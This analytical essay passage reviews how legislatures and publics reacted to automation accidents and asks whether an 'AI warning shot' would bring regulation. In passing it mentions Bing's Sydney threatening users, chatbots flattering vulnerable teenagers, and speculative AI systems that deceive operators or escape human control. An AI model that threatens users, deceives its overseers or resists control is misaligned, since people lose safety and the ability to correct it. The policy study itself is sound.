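Congress has also reacted to a human error by requiring more automation. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had been texting. Thirty-four days later, President Bush signed a law requiring railways to install positive train control on their main passenger lines and on lines carrying the most dangerous chemicals. The system stops a train automatically if the engineer misses a signal or goes too fast.

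That was faster than the Patriot Act, and the law covered most of the country's large railways. But the House had passed a version of the bill in 2007, and the Senate had passed its own six weeks before the crash. The NTSB had been asking for automatic train control since a collision in 1969. The crash got negotiators to finish quickly, and probably helped move the deadline up from 2018, the date in the Senate's version, to 2015.

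### What the large responses had in common

The table leaves out the South African gun. It grades prior agenda on the same scale as before.

| Accident | Deaths | Cause | Prior agenda | Federal statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | About 90 in New York City, by a later estimate | Mostly agreed | Most | After 725 days |
| Chatsworth, 2008 | 25 | Agreed | Most | After 34 days |
| Washington Metro, 2009 | 9 | Agreed | Little | After 1,110 days |
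| Toyota, 2009–10 | Disputed | Disputed | Little | No new design rule |
| Flash crash, 2010 | None | Disputed | Some | None |
| Tempe, 2018 | 1 | Shared | Some | None |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 | Mostly agreed | Some | 658 days after the second crash |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None confirmed | Agreed | Little | None |

Excluding Chatsworth, where a person made the error, three of the seven accidents led to a federal statute with binding rules for an industry. That proportion is almost certainly higher than for automation accidents in general, because all seven are well known, some of them because of the law that followed.

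Death tolls only partly explain which disasters lead to laws. The Metro crash killed nine people and led to a statute, while the first 737 MAX crash killed 189 and did not. Deaths help draw legislators' attention, but the blackout drew it mainly because 50 million people lost power.

How quickly a law passes after an accident seems to depend most on whether a solution is ready. The Chatsworth law took about a month because most of the work was already done. The Metro law took three years because the administration had to propose new powers and Congress had to find a bill to include them in. The quickest laws are also harder to credit to an accident, since they tend to be the ones that might have passed anyway.

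Investigators largely agreed on the cause of each of the four accidents that led to statutes, but not on the causes in the Toyota, flash crash and Tempe cases. But a clear cause is not enough, because the CrowdStrike outage led to no statute even though nobody seriously disputed what had gone wrong.

The CrowdStrike outage may have differed because no federal agency was responsible for approving or supervising security software. After the blackout and the Metro crash, Congress could give an existing regulator a specific power it lacked. Chernobyl exposed a similarly specific gap, as no treaty required a country to warn its neighbours. Creating a new regulator takes longer and gives opponents more to object to. With only eight cases, however, the lack of deaths in the CrowdStrike outage would explain the result just as well.

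The grid standards, the transit safety powers, the requirement for positive train control and most of the 2020 aircraft law are still in force, but the deadlines in these laws have not always held. In October 2015, two months before railways had to have positive train control working, Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with further extensions to 2020 for railways that had made enough progress. The railways finished in December 2020, twelve years after the Chatsworth collision.

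## How long public concern lasted and whom people blamed

Congress and the agencies took months or years to act after each accident, so it matters whether the public was still worried by then. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that Americans rarely stay focused on a domestic problem for long, even if nobody has solved it. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post, reprints much of the essay. Downs described five stages:

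1. A problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which also feels confident of a quick solution.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements many of them benefit from.
4. Interest declines as people get discouraged or bored, or a newer problem distracts them.
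5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but agencies and programmes set up while interest was high usually survive.

Downs thought public concern faded this way mostly for problems that hurt a minority while benefiting a majority or a powerful group. Automation accidents fit that description well, since they hurt few people, and many like the cheap trades and flights that automation allows.

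*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the claim about what survives. It counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Activity in most fields had a clear peak, and in the fields where the periods before and after could be compared, it averaged 66 percent higher after the peak. But the decades compared were unequal in length, because the paper's "1930s" began in March 1933 and its "1970s" ran to mid-1982. In transport, the field closest to two of the three accidents, the counts average about 2.2 changes a year before the 1960s peak and 1.8 after it. The counts also don't measure how strict regulation was.

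People can stop paying attention to a problem without changing their minds about it. The research institute Resources for the Future reviewed about a decade of polls and found that pollution had largely disappeared from people's lists of the biggest problems, but that support for environmental protection had lasted.

### Fear of self-driving cars

The motoring association AAA has regularly asked US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

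| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

AAA carried out the April 2018 survey a few weeks after Elaine Herzberg's death (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). Fear had risen ten points since December. If each survey had about a thousand respondents, chance alone would rarely move the figure by more than four or five points, so the rise was probably real. Herzberg's death may not have caused all of it, because a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in California five days later.

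Using December 2017 as the baseline also makes the rise in fear after the crash look larger. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reported more fear in early 2017 than a survey found just after the crash. Those two surveys alone would suggest that drivers had become slightly less afraid.

About a year after the crash, fear was still eight points higher than in December 2017, and AAA blamed several "high-profile" accidents, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*. By 2021, about three years after the crash, fear had fallen below its December 2017 level. However, AAA's later surveys separately count people who are unsure, 26 percent in 2025 according to InsideEVs, and some of them might have said they were afraid if forced to choose. The share who would trust a self-driving car has stayed low throughout. Kelley Blue Book gives 15 percent for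 2022, 9 percent for 2024 and 13 percent for 2025. The 2025 survey covered 888 people and had a margin of error of 4.4 points.

The largest rise in the series, from 55 to 68 percent, came in the 2023 survey. AAA published that survey seven months before the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and no single accident explains the rise. Since the percentage can evidently rise that much without a disaster, it is harder to attribute the smaller rise in 2018 to one.

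The fear also has not faded in the way Downs's theory might suggest. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) analysed a yearly survey of licensed drivers and found that comfort with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars declined over those years, although comfort with driverless trains increased. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71 percent of adults would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7 percent would be extremely or very comfortable.

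These questions measure what people say when asked, whereas Downs was writing about how much they think about a subject unprompted. Someone can dislike the idea of robotaxis for years without ever mentioning it to a legislator. AAA also asked about riding in a self-driving car, while Herzberg was a pedestrian.

### Willingness to fly on the 737 MAX

Pollsters had no reason to ask about the 737 MAX before it crashed, so there is no baseline for measuring whether confidence recovered. After the crashes, many people said they wanted to avoid the plane. In a Barclays survey of 1,756 people in May 2019, 52 percent said they would choose a different aircraft if the flights were otherwise identical, according to AirlineRatings' *Survey finds 1 in 5 will never be comfortable flying the MAX*. Atmosphere Research Group, a travel consultancy, surveyed 2,000 US travellers, and 40 percent said they would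 book a more expensive flight to avoid it, according to Travel Weekly.

The share of American adults familiar with the crashes fell by about 11 points in 19 months, even though the grounding kept the aircraft in the news for most of that time. In a Reuters poll of 2,008 adults, conducted online between 30 April and 2 May 2019, half said they were familiar with the crashes (Ipsos, 2019). In a second Reuters poll, of 1,005 adults on 8 and 9 December 2020, only 39 percent were familiar with them, and almost a quarter had never heard of them (Ipsos, 2020).

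In the December poll, 57 percent said they were unlikely to fly on a MAX "right now", and 45 percent said they would be unlikely to once it had been back in service for six months. But Ipsos had asked about the crashes earlier in the questionnaire, so Kahn and Rucinski (2020), in *U.S. fliers less familiar with Boeing 737 MAX crashes two years on*, described people as wary once reminded of them. Asked what mattered most when buying a ticket, 41 percent chose price and 3 percent chose the aircraft's maker or model. And 44 percent had never flown for personal reasons even before the pandemic, so airlines had little business to lose from some of the people who were reluctant to fly on a MAX.

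Actual bookings looked very different. American Airlines resumed MAX flights on 29 December 2020 and let passengers switch to another aircraft for free. In the first week, all but one of its 14 MAX flights were more than 90 percent full, Skift (2021) reported, although the airline had filled an average of 65 percent of its seats in the first nine months of 2020. This is weak evidence on its own, because it was a holiday week and the first flights carried officials and aviation enthusiasts.

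A master's thesis had reached a similar conclusion before the aircraft returned. Zhang (2020), in *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*, compared advance bookings on American Airlines and Air Canada for dates before and after each airline planned to bring the MAX back, and found no statistically significant avoidance of the aircraft. Zhang had to count occupied seats on the airlines' online seat maps, which miss passengers who have not yet chosen a seat, and the pandemic had left few people booking trips for that autumn. The study could therefore easily have missed a modest boycott.

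Zhang's supervisor, Arnold Barnett of MIT, had predicted that the MAX would soon be flying full. In INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020), he pointed to the DC-10, which regulators grounded after a 1979 crash in Chicago. Within six months of the crash, traffic data showed no sign that passengers were avoiding the plane. Barnett also noted that airlines' pricing software cuts fares on flights that sell badly. This helps fill seats, so a full MAX doesn't prove that nobody was avoiding it. About half a year after the MAX returned, the airline reporters Russell and Unnikrishnan found in *The 737 Max Is Back* (2021) that most passengers did not know they were on one, and that those who knew didn't seem to care.

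The reaction to 11 September lasted much longer. Barnett notes that US airlines carried 9 percent fewer passengers in August 2002 than a year earlier, and these people were avoiding every kind of aircraft. Judged by passenger behavior, the reaction to the MAX crashes fell far short of the 9/11 comparison made in 2007.

Public attention was already fading when Congress passed its strongest measure. President Trump signed the certification act less than three weeks after the second Ipsos poll and two days before American's first flight. By then, fewer than four in ten Americans were familiar with the crashes, but the committee staff and the victims' families were still working on the bill. Congress can evidently pass a law after most of the public has stopped being alarmed, at least when a smaller group is still concerned.

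The worry could also come back. After a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in January 2024, Morning Consult (2024) found that Boeing's net trust among recent flyers (the share who trusted the company minus the share who distrusted it) had fallen 23 points since December, to 10. Morning Consult suggested that people might see the blowout as part of a pattern, since the MAX had crashed before. That fits Downs's last stage, in which a problem occasionally recaptures attention, though distrust of Boeing over missing bolts differs from fear of its software.

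### Investor confidence after the flash crash

A week after the flash crash, TABB Group, a financial research firm, began surveying market professionals about their confidence in the structure of the US stock market. Since the first survey came after the crash, respondents' confidence may already have fallen.

| Survey | High or very high confidence | Weak or very weak |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | 53% | 15% |
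| June 2012 | 36% | 31% |
| May 2013 | 30% | 39% |
| July 2014 | 56% | 18% |

Fox Business' *Survey* gives the results up to 2013, and TABB Group's *Confidence in US Equity Market Structure High Say 56% of Industry Professionals* gives those for 2014. Confidence was lowest three years after the crash and took 50 months to return to its level from a week after the crash.

The share of survey respondents with very high confidence fell from 12 percent in May 2010 to 2 percent in August 2012 (Mondo Visione). Confidence would have risen if concern had faded, but other failures had happened in the meantime. Technical problems disrupted Facebook's first sale of shares to the public in May 2012, and the August survey came days after the Knight Capital failure. When people were asked in June 2012 about damage to confidence, 39 percent picked the flash crash and 37 percent the Facebook sale, according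 to HuffPost's *Facebook IPO Nearly As Bad For Investor Confidence As Flash Crash*. The flash crash may have made people readier to see a pattern in the later failures, but these surveys can't be used to separate its effect from theirs.

They are also weak evidence of what voters thought. The 232 respondents in July 2014 included academics and journalists as well as traders, and a change in who answered could move the results by several points.

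Ordinary investors expressed their views by withdrawing money. They took $12.3 billion out of stock funds in the week after the crash, having put in $13.2 billion during April, according to InvestmentNews' *Bond stampede turning mutual fund world on its head*. In September, SEC chairman Schapiro (2010) said in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* that money had left these funds every week since 6 May. She acknowledged that there might be various reasons but found the trend troubling.

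The crash was probably only a small part of why investors withdrew money from stock funds. By mid-June, the funds had had net withdrawals for seven straight weeks, according to *Stock funds shrivel for seventh straight week* (Barr, 2010). Counting back from 16 June, the first of those weeks ended on 5 May, the day before the crash. Investors were also worried about European debt, and the average stock fund investor lost 8 percent in May, according to PLANSPONSOR's *May Net Fund Outflow Slowed* (2010), which put that month's withdrawals at only 0.3 percent of the money in stock funds.

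Investors had begun withdrawing money from stock funds long before that spring, taking out a net $244 billion between January 2008 and July 2010, according to InvestmentNews' *Making sure the market isn't being gamed*. They took out more than $125 billion in 2011 (Financial Planning's *Mutual Funds' Gains Lowest Since Credit Crisis*). Fund flows had not recovered by the end of that year, but the withdrawals do not show that investors feared trading software for 20 months. The industry's own economist, Reid (2010), in *July 2010 Data Show Continued Trend Toward Bond Funds*, thought investors might be making a broader change in how they divided their savings.

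### Blame when a person and a machine share control

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues studied how people assign blame for a crash. Participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a pedestrian died. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine.

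In some stories the main driver was on a safe course, and the second driver wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian. Participants put more of the blame on the second driver, whether it was a person or a machine. In other stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. When one of those drivers was a person and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public might underreact to faulty software in cars with shared control, and that federal rules might work better than leaving safety standards to juries.

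Other experiments suggest that people are harder on machines. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Peng Liu and Yong Du, 2022) reports four experiments with 1,045 participants on equivalent crashes caused by either the human or the automated driver of a partly automated car. Participants judged the automated driver's crashes more harshly and gave more blame to the automation and its creators. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado, 2021) found that people made some allowance for difficult road situations but still blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers.

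Something similar happens with mistakes that hurt nobody. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants watch an algorithm or a person make forecasts. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in the person after seeing them make the same mistake.

These findings can be reconciled if people judge a machine harshly when it fails by itself but shift blame to any person who also failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs an impact. However, all of this evidence comes from short hypothetical cases or forecasting tasks, and blaming a machine does not show what law a participant thinks should follow.

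The Tempe crash closely resembles the stories in which both drivers fail, and the NTSB and prosecutors blamed the operator more than Uber, as one would expect from Awad and colleagues' results. Officials had other reasons too, since negligence is much easier to prove against one person than against a company.

The 737 MAX crashes fit the experiments' findings less well. The pilots were in the position of a second driver who fails to correct the machine, yet investigators and Congress mostly blamed Boeing and its design. The most likely reason is that the Lion Air pilots didn't know MCAS existed, while the drivers in the experiments had a fair chance to step in.

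After the flash crash, investment firms disagreed about what to blame. In TABB's May 2010 survey, 37 percent named high-frequency traders as the main cause, 35 percent a rule on routing orders between exchanges, and 20 percent execution algorithms, programs that carry out large orders in small pieces (The Trade's *US buy-side confidence in market structure low*). The official report later gave the central role to an execution algorithm. Investment firms use these algorithms themselves, which may have made them more inclined to blame high-frequency traders.

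The Cruise taxi had no operator on board to blame, and California sanctioned the company. As more cars run without a driver, the experiments in which a machine fails while operating alone become a better guide to public reactions than those in which a human and a machine share control.

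## What the record implies for AI warning shots

Many people who work on AI safety hope that a limited AI disaster will persuade governments to act before a much larger one. Public anger is only part of what that requires. On this theory, five things have to happen in order:

1. An AI system causes serious harm, or nearly does, while there is still time to act.
2. People agree that AI was the cause.
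3. They conclude that more capable systems could do something much worse.
4. A policy window opens.
5. Governments adopt adequate rules, and the rules last.

The third step makes this different from ordinary safety regulation. A regulator responding to a plane crash tries to prevent similar crashes, whereas governments responding to a warning shot would have to prevent a kind of disaster that nobody has seen. All five steps would also have to happen. If each had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent.

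### The hopeful case

Early writers on AI safety, especially the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, tended to assume that a dangerous system would seem fine until it was too late to stop it. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this assumption now looks weaker because AI systems have turned out to be very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, and because progress may be gradual. A system with such uneven abilities might try something harmful and fail in public.

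Those who are hopeful also think governments can respond well. In the discussion under Nate Soares's *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), one reader listed strong government responses to past threats, including the responses to 9/11 and the Y2K computer bug, the tracking of dangerous asteroids, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The reader thought the response to an AI disaster would depend on details such as how suddenly the harm came and whether decision-makers felt at risk themselves. Apart from the response to 9/11, these efforts addressed dangers that had not yet killed anyone, so they are better evidence that governments can act without a disaster than that a disaster makes them act.

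Most supporters of the theory don't expect a disaster to be enough on its own. Policy windows are short and a good bill takes months to draft, so they want proposals ready beforehand, along with officials who understand them. *Preparing for a warning shot* describes this work as neglected and especially useful for ambiguous events. Another reader of Soares's post pointed out that activists in other fields expect to spend six to ten years on a major reform and to fail several times along the way. The reader's example was an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped persuade Congress to let Medicare negotiate drug prices.

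The accidents covered earlier support the case for preparation. Congress acted far sooner after the Chatsworth rail crash, when it had a bill nearly finished, than after the Washington Metro collision, when it had none. Preparation clearly speeds up a response, but it is harder to show that it makes one more likely.

Warning shots might also help without any new law. A third reader suggested that one could lead the top AI companies to slow down or put more effort into safety, which might give researchers a couple of extra years. Uber did something like this when it stopped its road tests the day after Elaine Herzberg's death. But its competitors weren't required to do the same, and they soon overtook it.

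### Soares on COVID-19

Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated the pandemic as a practice run for AI. In early 2021 he urged people to use it to improve governments' handling of biological risks. One obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous or more contagious to study it. Soares thought this should be far easier to stop than reckless AI development. Governments often pay for it, and only a few researchers want to do it, whereas enormous commercial interests favour AI. Yet by 2022 he believed campaigners had achieved almost nothing. He saw little reason to expect sensible policy on AI if millions of deaths could not produce it on an easier problem.

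Readers disputed how complete the failure was. One said that $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was no longer in President Biden's main spending bill, and another replied that Congress had still approved smaller sums. A British reader said it had been easy to influence policy during the pandemic. In May 2025, long after this exchange, President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a new policy. This was roughly what Soares had wanted, but it came more than five years after the pandemic began.

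The pandemic is also a flawed test, because nobody has established whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. If it came from an animal market, it was not a warning about gain-of-function research. The process stopped at the second step, agreement on the cause, so COVID-19 shows little about what governments would do after a disaster that everyone blamed on AI. It does show that a huge death toll isn't enough to bring sweeping regulation when the cause is disputed.

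### Near misses and confused disasters

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that the term "warning shot" has a circular definition, calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. People could see the threats as hostile behavior that the AI system's makers had not intended, or as a harmless bug that Microsoft would soon patch. Because Sydney could not carry out the threats, people found them funny and made jokes and songs about them.

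Gwern defines a warning shot as an event in which nothing bad happens, since people would otherwise call it a disaster. A near miss can therefore reassure people as easily as it alarms them. They get used to small failures and take more risks, which is called the normalization of deviance. Lion Air did much the same when it put its 737 MAX back into service the morning after a crew narrowly recovered from the MCAS fault.

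Gwern's argument is weaker for events that kill people, the kind most supporters of the theory have in mind. It also doesn't fit the door-plug blowout, a near miss that the FAA took seriously at once because officials had come to expect the worst from Boeing after two earlier crashes.

The founder of a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development draws advice from that point in an essay on warning shots as "cavalry". In the essay's hypothetical scenario, an AI system in charge of hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive-care patients, and the hospitals at first blame power cuts, bad software updates or sabotage. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. The founder concludes that a disaster will have an effect only if campaigners have already taught the public what it would mean, and that hoping for one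 is callous and distracts from this work.

The years of argument over the flash crash suggest that the confusion is realistic. But the essay probably overstates the general public's role. Committee staff and bereaved relatives who understood the cause of the MAX crashes mattered more to the 2020 aircraft act than the public, since most people's attention had already faded.

### Why the cost of disaster cancels out

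*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a mathematical reason for doubting that a warning shot would slow the race to build advanced AI. Its author, David Tan, describes two rivals, such as the United States and China, who could each deploy a powerful AI system first. The leader pays a development cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, and the follower gets a share S of that value. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

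leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is identical in both lines. When a rival compares leading with following, it cancels out. As long as S is below one half, leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D appears nowhere in that condition.

Suppose the system is worth 100 and costs 10 to develop, the winner takes everything, and there is an even chance of a disaster in which each side loses 1,000. The leader expects to lose 460 and the follower 500, so leading is better by 40. If a warning shot then convinces both sides that they would each lose 2,000 in a disaster, the expected losses rise to 960 and 1,000, and leading is still better by 40.

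The result can be worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each believes its own system would be safe 50 percent of the time and its rival's only 40 percent. Leading then has an extra advantage of a tenth of D, because it keeps the rival's system off the market. A warning shot that doubled D would double that advantage and speed up the race.

The cancellation depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the follower's rival will deploy anyway. If both sides could reliably hold back, each would end up with about zero instead of losing 460, and the size of the disaster would matter a great deal. Tan acknowledges an earlier model by researchers at RAND in which mutual restraint is stable if the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the situation before a race starts, whereas his describes a race already under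 way. Tan assumes that such a race can no longer be called off, but whether it can is largely a political question.

The result also changes in these cases:

- **Liability.** If the leader alone would forfeit another 100 in a disaster, its expected loss in the first example rises to 510, and following becomes better. Tan suggests making developers post money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate.
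- **A shared prize.** If the follower gets 45 percent of the value, leading is worthwhile only when the system is worth more than 200, so neither side rushes to deploy one worth 100.
- **A verified lead.** A leader who can confirm that its rival is far behind can afford to wait. Near the finish, though, the same information might push the side that is behind into deploying an unsafe system.
- **Unequal harm.** The model assumes that a disaster hurts both sides equally. If it would hurt the leader more, part of the cost no longer cancels.

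A warning shot might change people's minds about how likely a disaster is, as well as how costly it would be. In the first example, cutting the chance of a safe system from 50 to 25 percent raises the value at which leading becomes worthwhile from 20 to 40. The higher threshold provides some deterrence, but far too little to stop anyone from deploying a system worth 100.

Tan accepts that a warning shot would matter if it made governments impose liability or share the prize. Most supporters of the theory expect warning shots to work through governments, so the model is a better argument against relying on companies' self-restraint than against expecting regulation. Past accidents also differed in that Knight Capital and Boeing bore much of the cost of their own failures, so those costs did not cancel out. Tan lists a crash set off by a trading algorithm as a possible warning shot. After the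 real flash crash, trading firms kept competing on speed but accepted price limits that applied equally to all.

### Each step against the record

Past accidents can't show whether a warning would come early enough, because no greater catastrophe followed them. But they suggest that an early warning gives fewer people a reason to act, even though it leaves more time to do so. Self-driving cars were easiest to regulate when Herzberg died, but federal officials turned to driving rules only once the cars were common.

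Agreement on an accident's cause has been possible but slow, except after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, when regulators could compare it with the first.

The third step, from the accident to a larger danger, has the worst record. Officials mostly confined their response to the industry where the accident had happened, and Congress did not extend the lessons of the 737 MAX to self-driving cars. Congress would probably find it harder to connect a chatbot's mistake to a future system that escapes human control than to connect an aircraft's software to a car's.

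The record is more encouraging in finance and aviation, where policy windows opened and many of the broad rules that passed are still in force. But these rules only made similar accidents less likely. For the warning-shot theory to hold, an accident must lead to rules that address accidents unlike it, and none of the three cases produced such rules.

### Reasons the record may not transfer

Past automation accidents were small compared with the disasters that AI researchers worry about. If an AI system killed 10,000 people, legislators would certainly feel more pressure to act. This is the best reason to expect a stronger response than past accidents drew, but it applies only if the first serious AI accident is that large, and smaller accidents are usually more common.

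The MAX also had a regulator that could ground it. General-purpose AI has no equivalent of the FAA in the United States, so the first binding measure would probably take longer or have to come from a state. Existing reporting rules might not help much. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets its thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Tempe crash and Knight Capital's $460 million loss would both fall far below them. Either MAX crash would exceed the casualty threshold.

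The software in the earlier cases was simple enough for investigators to find the rule that made MCAS move the tail and the logic that made Uber's software wait one second. Nobody can yet explain the workings of a large language model this way, which makes the cause of an accident easier to dispute and so weakens the second step. But people might be much more frightened by a system that seemed to deceive its operators than by one that misread a sensor, and that fear could strengthen the third step.

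The breadth of AI could both help and hinder regulation. A rule on a general-purpose model would apply in every industry that uses it, so legislators could regulate hospitals, banks and software companies at once without having to see the connection between them. Few companies build the most advanced models, which also makes them easier to supervise. But a bill this broad would face opponents in every industry it affects, and several congressional committees could claim jurisdiction over it. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 hit airlines, hospitals and banks at the same time, and Congress passed no law in response.

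The lack of a regulator and disputes over cause seem likely to matter most after a small or medium-sized accident, where they would make the response weaker than the one to the 737 MAX crashes. For a very large accident, the record is a poor guide to whether the response would be stronger or weaker.

### Laws on companion chatbots

The clearest recent response to harm from AI concerns companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with one. His mother sued the chatbot's maker that October and later supported SB 243, a California bill introduced in January 2025. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a teenager in California, died by suicide, and his parents blamed ChatGPT in a lawsuit that August.

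California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates AI companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says it is the first such law with protections designed for minors and that it lets injured people sue. New York passed a simpler law in May 2025 that took effect on 5 November (Mondaq's *State companion bot laws*). The New York law allows fines of up to $15,000 a day.

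California's SB 243 was already before the legislature when Raine died, and New York passed its law three months before the public heard of him. His death may have helped SB 243 through its final votes, but Setzer's is more likely to have prompted the bill.

Other states followed. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026, though it names only eleven. According to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026), Connecticut's law, in force since 1 October, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect signs of self-harm and to have a plan for responding.

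The early adopters also went further. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots the day he signed SB 243, but eleven months later he signed a law that requires developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and submit to independent audits. A picture in the Associated Press's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Raine's mother holding his photograph at an event for the new laws that month. In October 2026, New York banned a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18, such as claims to be a real person and messages that encourage secrecy (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). That law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state can seek penalties of up to $25,000 and will run a website for complaints (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026).

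These laws count as sweeping as defined here, because they bind a whole industry within each state. They are the best evidence for the hopeful case since the MAX. They are also surprising, because the companies dispute that their chatbots caused the deaths, and Gomez and colleagues note that it may be impossible to tell whether any single conversation made the difference. The harm is also spread thinly over a very large group. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 people a week, or 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Reporting rules triggered by one serious event would miss most of this harm.

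State legislators acted anyway, probably because the victims were children, both parties wanted to protect them, and the first set of duties cost companies little. A later accident that involved adults and called for expensive rules would lack those advantages. The chatbot laws restrict flattery and sexual content and require crisis procedures, but they don't address the larger danger of AI systems that might resist human control. California passed SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks, two weeks before SB 243. But SB 53 grew out of a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and no AI catastrophe preceded it.

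Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to Levy, they allege that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection law. These are enforcement cases, so even a complete victory for the states would bind only OpenAI. They may still influence other companies, which face the same laws and can read the complaints.

### Congress and its ready-made bills

Congress has done much less than the states. Eleven AI bills passed committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would make developers of advanced AI report incidents and submit to outside audits.

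Proposals would therefore already exist when an accident happened, as supporters of the warning-shot theory want. But their opponents can also prepare. In June two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). If a disaster happened soon, Congress might well turn to a bill like this. It could be the first national AI law and still leave people in California and New York with weaker protection than they have now.

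The next opportunity for AI regulation may come without an accident. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, even though AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. President Trump, who has warned states not to regulate AI, could still veto what Congress passes.

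### Cyberattacks and international declarations

The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026 tests a different version of the theory, since it involves misuse rather than an accident. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The agency described the attacks as faster and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said ordinary good security would stop nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

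No binding rule on AI seems to have followed so far, only warnings and advice. It is still early, since even the SEC took 181 days after the flash crash to adopt a broad rule on automated trading. But the response may also be weaker this time, because officials can blame the attackers, and the obvious remedy is better security, which may mean buying more AI. The attacks have also increased gradually, so there is no single day that people will remember.

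International responses have been equally soft. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

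Both came during the rise in cyberattacks, but they may not have been a response to it. Governments had been holding AI safety summits since 2023. Guterres's timetable is ambitious. Countries moved faster after Chernobyl, but only on two narrow treaties for which guidelines already existed.

| Concern | Accident or misuse | Response | Binding in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of young chatbot users | Accident, with a disputed cause | State laws on companion chatbots | Yes, in several states |
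| Harm to ChatGPT users | Accident, with a disputed cause | Lawsuits by eight states | No, and would bind only OpenAI |
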